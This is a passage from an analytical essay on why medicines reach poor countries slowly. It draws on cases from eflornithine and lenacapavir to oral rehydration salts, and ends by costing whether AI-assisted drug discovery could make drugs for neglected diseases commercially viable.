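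Eflornithine also slows hair growth. In 2000 US regulators approved Vaniqa, an eflornithine cream for women with unwanted facial hair, and Bristol-Myers Squibb and Gillette began selling it to customers who could pay. WHO and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had been looking for a new supply of the drug for patients in Africa, and the contrast between the two uses gave campaigners a powerful story.

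In 2001 the drug company Aventis, which had acquired eflornithine through mergers, signed a five-year, $25 million agreement with WHO. It provided free eflornithine and two older drugs for sleeping sickness, and supported control programmes. MSF handled shipping of the drugs. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*, a study of applications for drug names, cites eflornithine as a medicine that patients would now lack without such campaigns.

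Commercial interest in cancer helped to produce eflornithine, a treatment for sleeping sickness, and commercial interest in cosmetics later brought it back into use. But neither supplied Congolese hospitals with the drug after 1995. That took a donation, which was a deliberate intervention. We can't know whether Aventis would have agreed to it without the embarrassment caused by the face cream. If the cream was decisive, patients' access depended on the coincidence that their drug also worked on unwanted hair.

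Later improvements came from partnerships between companies and nonprofit drug developers. In 2009 WHO added a combination of eflornithine and nifurtimox, an older drug, to its list of essential medicines. The combination reduced infusions from 56 to 14. In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered acoziborole, which cures the disease with a single dose of tablets. The drug company Sanofi developed acoziborole with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a nonprofit.

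### The M72/AS01E tuberculosis vaccine

Eflornithine's manufacturer stopped making it after it was approved. The tuberculosis vaccine candidate M72/AS01E ran into difficulty before approval, when it needed an expensive final trial. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and the only licensed vaccine, BCG, dates from 1921. BCG protects young children against severe forms of the disease but gives adults little reliable protection.

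The drug company GSK developed M72/AS01E, a tuberculosis vaccine that combines a protein built from two pieces of the bacterium with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. GSK and Aeras, a nonprofit, paid for a mid-stage trial in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia with about 3,500 adults who carried the bacterium but were not ill. Over roughly three years, 13 people in the vaccine group developed tuberculosis of the lungs, compared with 26 in the placebo group (Tait et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019).

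The vaccine reduced cases by about half, in a disease for which no new vaccine had worked in adults for a century. But that estimate rests on only 39 cases, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about three-quarters. Regulators needed a much larger trial before they could approve the vaccine.

In 2020 GSK licensed its tuberculosis vaccine to the Gates Medical Research Institute, a nonprofit arm of the Gates Foundation, for use in countries with a high burden of the disease. GSK did not pay for the final trial, for which the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British health charity, promised about $550 million in 2023. GSK still supplies the vaccine's adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. It uses a higher dose of the same adjuvant in Shingrix, a shingles vaccine that earns billions of dollars a year, mostly in rich countries.

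The trial began in South Africa in March 2024. In 2025, the institute finished enrolling about 20,000 people in several African and Asian countries and expected results around 2028, so the vaccine candidate M72/AS01E is still unproven.

GSK's decision doesn't prove that low incomes were the only obstacle, because a reasonable company might have declined to spend $550 million on a vaccine with such uncertain evidence even for a richer market. But companies routinely pay for large final trials when they expect a large market, and this vaccine's potential benefit was enormous.

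Philanthropy filled only part of the gap. The Gates Foundation increased its spending on tuberculosis research by $61 million in 2023, and Impact Global Health says most of the extra vaccine money went toward the vaccine candidate M72/AS01E. Tuberculosis research received $806 million in total that year. Countries had agreed on a target of $5 billion a year, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025).

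### How much of the burden is truly neglected?

Critics can accept these histories and still doubt that missing drugs explain much of the ill health in poor countries. Much of it comes from conditions that rich countries also have, and many of the infections can already be prevented or cured. In this view, the main failure is that people lack access to existing prevention and treatment.

Amir Attaran, a lawyer and immunologist, gave this view some support in 2004. He examined 319 products on WHO's list of essential medicines in 65 low- and middle-income countries and found patents in only 1.4% of product-country combinations. Most of the medicines were therefore open to cheap competition, yet many patients still went without them. Attaran blamed poverty far more than patents. His study was about access rather than research, but it shows that the world could do a lot of good by getting existing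 medicines to more people.

The table of new drugs also supports the critics' argument. Tropical diseases and tuberculosis together caused 12.4% of DALYs in low- and middle-income countries, while the four disease groups common in rich countries caused almost 30%. Much of the rest came from other infections, injuries, malnutrition and complications of pregnancy and birth.

Even the 12.4% overstates how much harm is due to a lack of inventions. Diarrhoeal diseases caused 73 million of the 160 million DALYs from neglected diseases worldwide in 2004, according to the figures Pedrique and colleagues use. Clean water prevents much diarrhoea, and a cheap solution of sugar and salts prevents most deaths from dehydration. Better delivery of old remedies would help more of these patients than a new drug would, though a new drug would help some.

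Neglected diseases other than diarrhoea caused about 87 million DALYs, or 5.7% of the world total, compared with 80 million for cancer in the same data. Between 2000 and 2011, companies produced 81 new chemical entities for cancer and three for these diseases.

How much of that 5.7% lacks an adequate product depends on what counts as adequate. Late-stage sleeping sickness was technically treatable throughout the 1990s, because doctors had melarsoprol. Tuberculosis is curable, but the standard course of drugs takes months, and resistant strains are harder to treat. Pedrique and colleagues tried to apply a consistent standard, under which a disease had no crucial gap if it could be prevented or had at least two safe and effective treatments that suited local conditions. Only 11 of the 49 diseases met this standard. Another 25 had gaps that researchers were working on, and 13 had gaps but no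 clinical trials under way.

Those are counts of diseases, with a rare infection weighted the same as malaria, so they do not translate directly into a share of the disease burden. Several of the authors also worked for MSF or the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which campaign for more research. A cautious estimate is that neglected diseases that needed better products accounted for about 5% to 10% of the world's disease burden in the early 2000s. The lower end leaves out diarrhoea, and the upper end includes nearly all of it. Even the lower end may be slightly too high, because some of the diseases it covers already had good treatments. The share was somewhat higher in poor countries, where these diseases are concentrated.

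This estimate leaves out technology that exists but is poorly suited to poor countries, such as a medicine that needs constant refrigeration, even when it treats a disease found in both rich and poor countries. Including these cases would increase the number of people whose needs research has not met, though adapting a technology usually costs less than inventing a new one.

### Was the science too hard?

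Drugs for tropical diseases might also be scarce because they are hard to develop. Parasites have complicated life cycles, and some infections can evade the immune system for years. If researchers had tried hard and failed, more money would have achieved little.

HIV still has no licensed vaccine after decades of effort, even though it has many patients in rich countries. Vaccine research received $671 million in 2023, more than half of the HIV funding in the G-FINDER survey. Companies halved their spending on HIV vaccines that year, after a late-stage candidate had failed in two trials.

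Companies had little to offer when AIDS appeared in the early 1980s, but by 1999 they had brought 20 antiviral drugs to market. Trouiller and colleagues credit political commitment in wealthy countries and the prospect of high returns there. Tropical diseases caused nearly twice as many DALYs as HIV but had only 13 new drugs in 25 years. Nobody can compare exactly how hard it was to develop drugs for each, but it was not easy for HIV.

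There is also direct evidence that companies put little effort into these diseases. A survey cited by Trouiller and colleagues asked the world's 20 largest drug companies about their research on malaria, tuberculosis, sleeping sickness and two other parasitic infections, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis. Of the 11 that replied, seven had spent less than 1% of their research budgets on any of the five in the previous year, and eight had spent nothing on the three most neglected. Companies that had done little research may have been less likely to reply, so the true effort could have been even smaller.

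According to Trouiller and colleagues, researchers had published more on the biology of the parasites behind leishmaniasis and sleeping sickness than on any others, yet almost no products had resulted. In an earlier article, *Drugs for neglected diseases*, Trouiller, Torreele and colleagues argued that drug discovery was "not the major bottleneck". According to an MSF conference report, the largest gap is where public laboratories must hand promising research to companies that can develop it.

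These sources share a campaigning interest in the question, and scientific difficulty could also help explain the lack of new drugs, since basic knowledge of a parasite doesn't guarantee a safe drug. But Lichtenberg, who was outside that group, compared new medicines with disease burden and also thought weak incentives were the most plausible explanation. Scientific difficulty also can't explain why a company stopped making eflornithine, a drug that worked.

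The two explanations also reinforce each other, because a hard problem needs more attempts and a poor market pays for fewer. Trouiller and colleagues found that clinical development in the United States during the 1990s averaged 8.8 years for neglected diseases and 5.4 years for other conditions. They blamed the delay on weak markets and a lack of money, although the difficulty of running trials in remote places may have contributed. Poor incentives probably explain most of the shortage of drugs, while difficult biology is a larger part of the explanation for missing vaccines.

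### What the record implies for AI

The history of tropical diseases is most relevant to new medicines for conditions that affect few rich people. For these conditions, a promising candidate often wasn't enough. Eflornithine had regulatory approval and M72/AS01E had encouraging human data, but expected sales were too low to attract the money they needed. If AI only makes candidates easier to find, the result may be more candidates waiting for trials.

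PATH warns of a "valley of death" in funding because many products for neglected diseases are already reaching the costly clinical stage just as donors cut back. In 2024 the Gates Foundation gave $19.5 million to the company Schrödinger to apply its computational drug-discovery platform to neglected diseases. The grant may well yield good molecules, but the planned cost of the M72/AS01E trial alone is about 28 times that amount.

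The record from 1975 to 2011 is a poorer guide to what would happen if AI made the whole process cheaper. Companies neglected these diseases at the research costs of the time, and a large enough fall in costs could make some of them profitable to work on, as with river fever. For that to happen, AI would have to lower the cost of trials and manufacturing as well as discovery, and the record includes no comparable fall in costs.

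We can't infer much about AI software for clinics from counts of drugs and vaccines. Adapting software to a new country costs much less than a drug trial, so a smaller market might be enough to attract developers.

Companies already have a reason to invent drugs for conditions that rich and poor people share, such as cancer and heart disease. But approval doesn't ensure that those drugs reach poor patients, because a regulator approves a new drug only once, whether a thousand people end up taking it or a billion.

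## How quickly do medicines invented for rich countries reach poor ones?

Amodei is optimistic about access partly because he thinks medicines generally come into use once someone has developed them. Drugs invented for rich countries are a fair test of that view because the research is already done, and any remaining delay comes from what happens after invention.

### Delays in launching new drugs

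Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug with peak American sales of more than $1 billion a year, went on sale in Egypt in 1999, twelve years after its approval in the United States. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman show in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* that such delays are common. They followed 642 drugs that first went on sale somewhere in the world between 1983 and 2002. They recorded when each drug's active ingredient first reached the market, as a brand or a generic, in up to 76 countries.

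Ten years after the drugs first appeared, companies had made 41% of the possible launches, counting one for each drug in each country. After twenty years, they had still made fewer than half. A quarter of the drugs had reached the average high-income country after two years, but it took nine years for the same share to reach the average low-income country.

Some of the missing launches did no harm. A better drug may have come along, or the disease may have been rare in that country. Even in the United States, Germany or the United Kingdom, companies launched only about 60% of the drugs. But the gap between rich and poor countries persisted among drugs that US regulators had approved, which were probably better on average.

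Cockburn and colleagues explain the gap much as in the city fever example, by arguing that a company enters a country only if the profit it expects there exceeds the cost of entering. That cost can include running local trials and persuading insurers to pay, and the company must bear much of it again in each country, however small the market.

A launch also becomes less likely the longer it is delayed, because each year leaves less time on the patent to recover those costs. The estimates imply that a drug still missing from a country after eight years is less than half as likely to arrive in a given year as it was after one year, other things equal. Many drugs therefore never reach poor countries at all.

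Government policy made a large difference to how quickly new drugs arrived. Long patents on the drug itself shortened the delay by about 55%, compared with no such patents, while strict price controls lengthened it by about 25%. The first company to enter a market pays to register the drug and to teach doctors about it. Without a patent, rivals can then follow at less expense, so companies have little reason to go first.

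Governments that are keen to attract new drugs may adopt strong patents and take other helpful steps. Cockburn and colleagues tried to account for this by looking at changes within countries and by isolating policy differences that had outside causes. The estimated effects grew larger, and they were as strong in low- and middle-income countries as in rich ones. New drugs also arrived much faster where governments had adopted the WHO's list of essential medicines or had a national list of drugs that the public health system would supply.

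These results are good evidence about when a drug goes on sale, but a drug counts as launched even if only a few private pharmacies in the capital stock it at a price few people can pay. Longer patents can also do little more to speed up launches, because most countries had adopted a twenty-year term by the mid-2000s.

### Vaccines and the arrival of Gavi

Vaccines spread slowly too, although governments rather than patients usually decide whether to buy them. *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries* reports that high-income countries took an average of 13 years to begin hepatitis B vaccination, and low-income countries took 21. For the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia in young children, the averages were 9 and 19 years. Even products meant for poor countries can spread slowly. Low-income countries took about 12 years to start distributing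 insecticide-treated mosquito nets, which rich countries had little use for.

In 2004, only 13 low-income countries routinely gave children the Hib vaccine. By 2021, 99% of countries had introduced it, according to ContagionLive's *Addressing Vaccine Disparities*. Much of the credit probably belongs to Gavi, an international alliance founded in 2000 that finances vaccines for lower-income countries. Rethink Priorities' *Vaccine delivery* concludes that Gavi's support was instrumental in introducing several vaccines, including Hib, and largely removed cost as a barrier for eligible countries.

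Gavi's funding has not closed every gap. The HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancer, went on sale in 2006. ContagionLive reports that fifteen years later, 71% of low-income countries still did not offer it routinely, compared with half of middle-income countries and 12% of high-income ones.

NCIRS, an Australian immunisation research centre, found that high prices, limited domestic budgets and weak advisory bodies were holding back new vaccines in Asian middle-income countries that are too rich to qualify for Gavi's subsidies. A country that becomes richer can therefore find some vaccines harder to obtain, because it loses the subsidy before it can comfortably pay the market price.

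### HIV treatment

Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of antiretroviral drugs in 1996. The drugs turned a fatal infection into a chronic condition, but they cost more than $10,000 per patient a year, and most people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa. Annual AIDS deaths worldwide kept rising until 2004, when they reached 2.1 million, according to *Ending AIDS is within reach* (Kraus and Andre, 2026).

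In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, offered a three-drug combination to MSF for $350 a year. Cipla could do this because Indian law at the time allowed patents on methods of making a drug but not on the drug itself. A company that found its own way to make a drug could sell it, even if someone else had patented it elsewhere. It could also combine drugs from several patent holders in one pill, which simplified treatment.

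Cipla presented its offer as a humanitarian gesture, and activists had pressed the company to make it. But other Indian manufacturers soon offered lower prices, which suggests that the business could cover its costs. Competition therefore accounts for most of the roughly 97% fall from the rich-country price.

The market for Cipla's cheap pill needed political help to get started. In South Africa, 39 drug companies went to court to block a law that would have made it easier to import cheaper medicines. They dropped the case in April 2001 after protests by the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African activist group, and its supporters abroad. Without such campaigns, Cipla might have found few countries willing to import its pill.

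The low price alone did not bring treatment to many people. In 2001, $350 was more than half of yearly output per person in sub-Saharan Africa. At the end of 2003, nearly three years after Cipla's offer, only about 400,000 people in all low- and middle-income countries were receiving treatment. A large share of them were in Brazil, where the government provided the drugs free.

The number of people on HIV treatment rose quickly once donors began to pay. Governments set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools donors' money, in 2002, and the United States launched PEPFAR in 2003. By the end of 2006, ten years after combination treatment had reached patients in rich countries, about two million people in low- and middle-income countries were on treatment. Even with this unusually large intervention, that was less than a third of those who needed it by the medical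 guidelines of the time. By 2024, more than 30 million people worldwide were taking the drugs.

The US government first promised PEPFAR $15 billion over five years, or $3 billion a year. If PEPFAR had spent all of it on drugs at $10,000 per patient per year, it could have treated 300,000 people at a time. At $350, the price after competition, the same money would have covered more than eight million. Donors could therefore have treated only a small share of patients without competition. But even at the lower price, the drugs would have reached few people without donors, mainly those who could afford a dollar a day and the citizens of a few governments willing to pay.

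Donors helped push the price down further. Large, predictable orders let manufacturers build bigger plants and plan ahead, and in 2003 former US president Bill Clinton's foundation negotiated a price of about $140 a year. Licensing became important later. The Medicines Patent Pool, created in 2010, persuades patent holders to let generic companies make newer HIV drugs for poorer countries. The standard treatment is now one pill a day and costs public programmes less than $45 a year under terms the Global Fund announced in 2023.

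Patients must take antiretrovirals for life, so treatment needs new funding every year. Kraus and Andre warn that falling attention and funding could undo much of the progress. So far, treatment has held up better than that warning might suggest. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* that countries the Global Fund supports have put over a million more people on antiretrovirals despite the cuts.

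A company could not repeat Cipla's move with a newly invented drug today, because India has granted patents on medicines themselves since 2005 to comply with world trade rules. The poorest countries are exempt from those rules, but few of them can make complex drugs. A generic manufacturer now usually has to wait for the patent to end, get the patent holder's permission or rely on a government to override the patent. The same would apply to most medicines that AI helps to invent.

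### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection, shows how much faster access can be when companies and donors plan for it. People need it only twice a year, and it is nearly 100% effective. Daily prevention pills, available since 2012, reduce the risk by 44% to 90%, depending mostly on whether people take them every day, according to Kraus and Andre.

US regulators approved lenacapavir for HIV prevention in June 2025, and its maker, Gilead Sciences, set a list price of $28,218 a year. UNAIDS (2025), the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, urged Gilead to lower the price. It cited research estimates that a generic version would cost $35 to $46 a year, or $25 if buyers committed to supplying five to ten million people.

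Gilead kept its American price, but in October 2024 it had already given six manufacturers royalty-free licences to sell generic lenacapavir in 120 poorer countries (Cullinan, 2026, *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir*). i-Base, a British HIV treatment information service, expected the generics to cost significantly more than $40 a year and noted that the price would depend on how many doses funders promised to buy. In September 2025 donors and nonprofits announced agreements with Indian manufacturers to sell the generics for $40 a year from 2027, about 1/700 of the US list price.

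Generic lenacapavir arrived slightly early. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared a version by the Indian company Dr. Reddy's about 16 months after it approved Gilead's. The decision lets donors buy it for use abroad, but Gilead's patent still keeps it out of American pharmacies. The first shipment reached Zambia on 25 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026). Uganda expected a delivery within days, and Zimbabwe will receive one in early 2027, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026).

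Gilead's own lenacapavir reached Zambia and other African countries in late 2025, before the generics were available. The Global Fund's *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) calls it the first HIV prevention product to reach rich and poorer countries in the same year.

Lenacapavir has reached few people in Africa so far. More than 125,000 had started it by early November 2026, and Rwanda launched it only on 29 November, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda Deploys Lenacapavir As HIV Prevalence Drops* (2026). Hetero, another Indian manufacturer, plans an initial supply of 300,000 vials for Zambia, Uganda and Zimbabwe, according to XOL Africa's *Hetero begins African rollout of generic HIV prevention drug lenacapavir* (2026). Each person needs two vials of Gilead's version every six months, so Hetero's supply would protect 75,000 people for a year if its vials are the same size.

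Donors' plans are larger. In December 2024 the Global Fund and PEPFAR set a goal of reaching two million people with lenacapavir over three years. They have since raised it to three million through 2028 (The Global Fund, *U.S. and Global Fund Expand Commitment to Long-Acting HIV Prevention*, 2026). AVAC (2026), which campaigns for HIV prevention, called the increase overdue and too little, and wants the drug to reach more than five million people a year. UNAIDS (2026) says that at least 20 million people need to be using some form of antiretroviral-based prevention by 2030.

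At $40 per person a year, the drug would cost $120 million annually for three million people and $800 million for 20 million. Those sums leave out nurses, HIV tests and transport. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) describes demand as far greater than Gilead's supply, but AVAC notes that Gilead has said it could make much more if buyers ordered it. Both can be true if "demand" means the number of people who want the injection, since most of them cannot order it themselves.

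This may be only partly a success for markets. Gilead gave up royalties, but it would probably have earned little in most of the 120 countries, and the licences keep cheap copies out of its richest markets. A profit-seeking company might also accept those terms to protect its reputation or to discourage governments from overriding its patents. But the speed depended heavily on intervention. Dr. Reddy's received financial, technical and regulatory help from Unitaid, a global health agency, and its partners, and donors are the main buyers.

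i-Base points out that the licences do not cover every country where volunteers took part in the final trials. People in the excluded countries must rely on whatever price Gilead negotiates with their governments.

Lenacapavir is also an unusually favourable case, because activists and donors had already spent more than twenty years building organisations that could negotiate for, buy and deliver HIV drugs. A new Alzheimer's drug would have no equivalent of the Global Fund to buy it.

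### Oral rehydration salts

Oral rehydration salts, a mix of sugar and salts dissolved in clean water to treat dehydration, have spread slowly for reasons that have little to do with price or patents. Researchers in Dhaka and Calcutta established their value by the early 1970s. No patent restricts them, and a packet costs well under a dollar. Yet fewer than half of children with diarrhoea in low- and middle-income countries receive them, and the disease still kills hundreds of thousands of young children a year.

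Zachary Wagner, Manoj Mohanan and colleagues investigated why few health providers in India prescribe oral rehydration salts for children with diarrhoea, even though most know that the salts are the right treatment. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, they sent actors to more than 2,000 private providers in two states. Each actor described a small child with diarrhoea to see what the provider would recommend.

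The experiment tested three possible reasons. Some actors said they would like the salts, to test whether providers held back because they thought patients didn't want them. Others said they would buy any medicine elsewhere, so the provider could not profit from recommending a more expensive one. The researchers also gave some providers the salts, to test whether shortages were the reason.

Asking for the salts raised the share of providers who prescribed them by 27 percentage points, and supplying providers with stock raised it by 7. Removing the profit motive made no difference on average, though it did at pharmacies. Wagner and colleagues estimate that providers' mistaken beliefs about what patients wanted accounted for 42% of the failure to prescribe the salts, shortages for 6%, and financial incentives for 5%. Software that only reminded these providers of the correct treatment might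 change little, since most of them already knew it.

An earlier trial in Uganda, which Wagner and other colleagues published in *PLOS Medicine* in 2019, pointed to price as another obstacle. In some villages, health workers brought free packets of the salts to people's homes before any child fell ill. About 77% of children who then had diarrhoea received the salts, compared with 56% in villages that carried on as usual. Vouchers for free packets, which parents had to collect, worked almost as well. Home visits by workers who sold the packets helped less. Even a very low price apparently put some parents off, and making the packets free mattered more than delivering them.

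The two trials measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. The Indian trial measured what providers recommended to someone who had already come for help, and the Ugandan trial measured what children received at home. Together they suggest that the obstacle varies from place to place, and that someone has to identify it in each one.

During the 1980s BRAC, a Bangladeshi nonprofit, sent workers to more than 12 million households to teach mothers to mix homemade oral rehydration solution. It paid the workers according to how much the mothers remembered. Bangladesh now has one of the world's highest rates of use, but it reached that rate with the help of a very large, deliberate intervention, even though the product costs almost nothing.

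### Four stages of access

A medicine can fail to reach poor patients at any of four stages. First, a company has to register it in the country and put it on sale. Second, the price has to fall toward marginal cost. Third, somebody has to buy enough of it. Fourth, health workers have to offer it and patients have to take it.

| Stage | Example of failure | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A quarter of new drugs took nine years to reach the average low-income country | Larger expected profits, long patents, essential medicines lists |
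| Price | HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 a year until 2001 | Generic competition, activism, licences |
| Purchase | At $350 a year, HIV treatment still reached only about 400,000 people by the end of 2003 | The Global Fund, PEPFAR, national budgets |
| Use | Fewer than half of children with diarrhoea receive rehydration salts | Patients' requests, free packets, teaching at home |

Expected profit helps most at registration, because a company has a reason to enter any market that will repay the cost. Its effect on price is mixed, since a patent gives a company a reason to bring a drug to a country early but also allows it to charge more than many patients can pay. In a study of 59 countries cited by Cockburn and colleagues, Margaret Kyle and Yi Qian found that patented drugs usually cost only modestly more than unpatented ones, with a smaller difference in poorer countries. HIV treatment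 was a severe exception.

The profit motive helps least when people have to buy a medicine, because companies can't raise their customers' incomes. Its record in getting medicines used is mixed. Companies train doctors and advertise, but they have little reason to promote a packet of oral rehydration salts that earns them a few cents. Public programmes struggle with this too. A study of 91 low- and middle-income countries by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and the WHO found that many children receive routine vaccines several weeks late.

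The losses at each stage multiply. If 60% of the patients who need a medicine get past each of the four obstacles, only 13% end up taking it. If a donor or a licence solves the problem of price completely, the share rises to 22%, a large improvement, but nearly four in five patients still go without. Saiqa Mullick of Wits RHI, a South African research institute working on the lenacapavir rollout, told Health Policy Watch that besides the $40 generic, countries also need clinics that are ready to deliver it and staff who feel confident offering it.

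## Will cheaper, AI-assisted drug discovery reach neglected diseases?

Donors and licences could get lenacapavir to Zambia sooner because Gilead had already invented it. Many neglected diseases have no such drug, and the most hopeful argument about AI is that it could make inventing one much cheaper. As with river fever, a large enough fall in costs would make some small markets profitable without a donor. *AI-powered drug discovery for neglected diseases*, a 2025 journal article, makes this case, citing faster identification of promising compounds and lower development costs.

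Cheaper research might also change who can develop drugs. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, a proposal for not-for-profit drug development, puts the odds of approval below 1% for a product in the laboratory and below 10% for one entering human trials. These risks have left the work almost entirely to specialised companies and their investors. A university or nonprofit that could find good candidates for a few million dollars each could afford to fail more often.

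### Where the money goes

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated costs from contracts that companies had signed for clinical trials between 2000 and 2018. Applying their percentages to their totals gives these costs per approved drug, in millions of 2018 dollars:

| Stage | Cash spent on the successful drug | Including failed candidates | Including failures and cost of capital |
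|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 12 | 139 | 353 |
| Human trials before approval | 117 | 312 | 466 |
| Regulatory review | 3 | 24 | 25 |
| Studies after approval | 41 | 41 | 35 |
| Total | 173 | 516 | 879 |

The cost of capital is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up.

Early research, which prepares drugs for human trials, makes up 40% of the total cost of developing an approved drug once failures and the cost of capital are included. It accounts for 7% of the cash spent on the successful drug itself, but only 8.5% of the candidates that enter this stage reach the market, so companies pay for about twelve candidates for each approved drug. They also spend this money first and wait longest to get it back.

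This helps explain why people disagree about whether discovery is expensive. Santoro (2026), in an article for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, argues that designing the molecule "was never the expensive part". That is true of the molecule that succeeds, but AI could still save a lot of money by making unsuccessful molecules cheaper or producing fewer of them.

Estimates of the total cost of developing a drug vary widely. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, found a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion for 38 drugs that US regulators approved in 2019. Excluding two unusually expensive drugs lowered the mean to $950 million. The often-quoted figure of $2.6 billion comes from an older study that relied on confidential company accounts. The share spent at each stage also varies. *Research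 and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports that a median of 83% of the investment came during human trials.

The table leaves out manufacturing costs, which companies pay out of sales revenue. Dubois and colleagues use an estimate that manufacturing and distribution together take up nearly half of revenue.

Drugs against infections cost the least to develop of the 13 types that Sertkaya and colleagues studied, at $379 million including failures and the cost of capital. About 15.5% of these candidates get from the laboratory to approval, almost twice the average. Most neglected diseases are infections, so AI may not have to cut development costs as much as the averages for all drugs suggest. However, the study covered drugs for the American market, and trials in remote clinics face additional problems. Vaccines can also cost much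 more to develop. The final trial of the vaccine M72/AS01E alone costs $550 million.

### What AI has made cheaper so far

AI has saved the most time and money before human trials begin. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, reports that it went from choosing a biological target to having a drug candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months, for roughly $2.6 million. According to Santoro, the same work traditionally took four to six years. The company's leading drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over twelve weeks among those on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres among those on a placebo.

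Testing rentosertib in humans has taken much longer than the 18 months spent on discovery. The drug entered human trials in 2021, and its final trial began in September 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, which would be about eight years after human trials began.

AI-discovered drugs have done well in Phase I, the small first trials that check safety. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that Boston Consulting Group researchers found 21 of 24 had passed, whereas about half of drugs have passed historically. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work in patients, only four of ten succeeded. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a similar pattern in newer data on small companies. Their AI-enabled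 programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above that of comparable programmes, but did no better than those programmes in Phase II.

The Phase I advantage may partly reflect the problems that companies choose. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the argument that most AI-derived drugs rely on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Santoro suggests that Phase II results are weaker because chemists have plenty of data on how molecules bind to proteins, but nobody may know whether blocking a given protein will help a patient. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, gives the example of an AI-identified drug candidate that failed to get beyond an early trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

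PitchBook, a financial data company, reads the Phase II record more favourably. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook puts the current industry average at 29%, which would make 40% an improvement. Ten trials are too few to establish whether it is one, and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that much of the underlying data comes from the companies themselves, which may be slower to disclose failures than successes.

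Preventing a failure in Phase II saves more money than preventing one in Phase I, because the company has already spent money on both discovery and Phase I. In Sertkaya and colleagues' model, 60% of drugs that enter Phase I move on to Phase II. Raising that to 87% would lower the cost per approved drug by about 12%, before the cost of capital, because companies would need fewer candidates for each success. Doubling the success rate in Phase II, from 36% to 72%, would lower the cost by about 29%.

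Drug development as a whole has not become faster either. Roland reports that development times across the industry grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, partly because enrolling patients in trials took longer.

As of October 2026, US regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in two large final-stage trials. The US Food and Drug Administration should decide on it in early 2027. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research declines to call it the first approved AI drug.

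All these trial results come from fairly old technology. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so neither it nor rentosertib is a good guide to what the AI of 2026 can do. Newer models may well choose better targets, but it will take years of trials to find out.

### How cheap would a drug have to be?

To see how much these savings could matter, suppose a drug for a neglected disease costs $1,000 million per approval, including failures and the cost of capital. Discovery accounts for $400 million and trials for $600 million, close to the split in Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates. The company expects the drug to earn $150 million after manufacturing and distribution costs. The company would therefore lose $850 million, and would go ahead only if somebody else covered that loss.

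| Scenario ($ million) | Discovery | Trials | Total cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Discovery 90% cheaper | 40 | 600 | 640 | 490 |
| Trials also 50% cheaper | 40 | 300 | 340 | 190 |
| Trials 82% cheaper instead | 40 | 110 | 150 | 0 |

A 90% cut in discovery costs removes less than half of the gap. The gap closes only when the total cost falls to $150 million. With discovery at $40 million, that leaves $110 million for trials. Even if AI made discovery free, trials would still have to become 75% cheaper.

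The cost of trials per approval can fall because each trial becomes cheaper or because fewer drugs fail. Avoiding failures can save only part of that cost, since companies still have to test the drugs that work. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, a drug that succeeds at every stage costs $173 million in cash, from laboratory work through post-approval studies. So even AI that could predict every failure in advance would not quite make an average drug profitable in a $150 million market. Trials would also have to become cheaper, for instance by enrolling patients faster or needing fewer of them.

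The calculation looks much better for a typical drug against infection. It costs $379 million to develop, including about $136 million before human trials and $192 million for trials before approval. Cutting the early research cost by 90% and halving the cost of those trials would bring the total to about $161 million. That is only $11 million more than the drug would earn, so slightly higher sales would remove the need for a subsidy.

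AI could therefore plausibly make drugs for some infections commercially viable. Tuberculosis is a better prospect than sleeping sickness, because many tuberculosis patients live in middle-income countries whose governments can pay something for treatment. If a sleeping sickness drug could earn only $5 million, the same savings would leave its developer $156 million short.

Where a gap remains, AI would let donors support more drugs with the same money. In the main example, $850 million would have closed the gap for one drug before AI. After both discovery and trials became cheaper, the same amount would close it for four drugs, with $90 million left over.

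### What AI companies are developing

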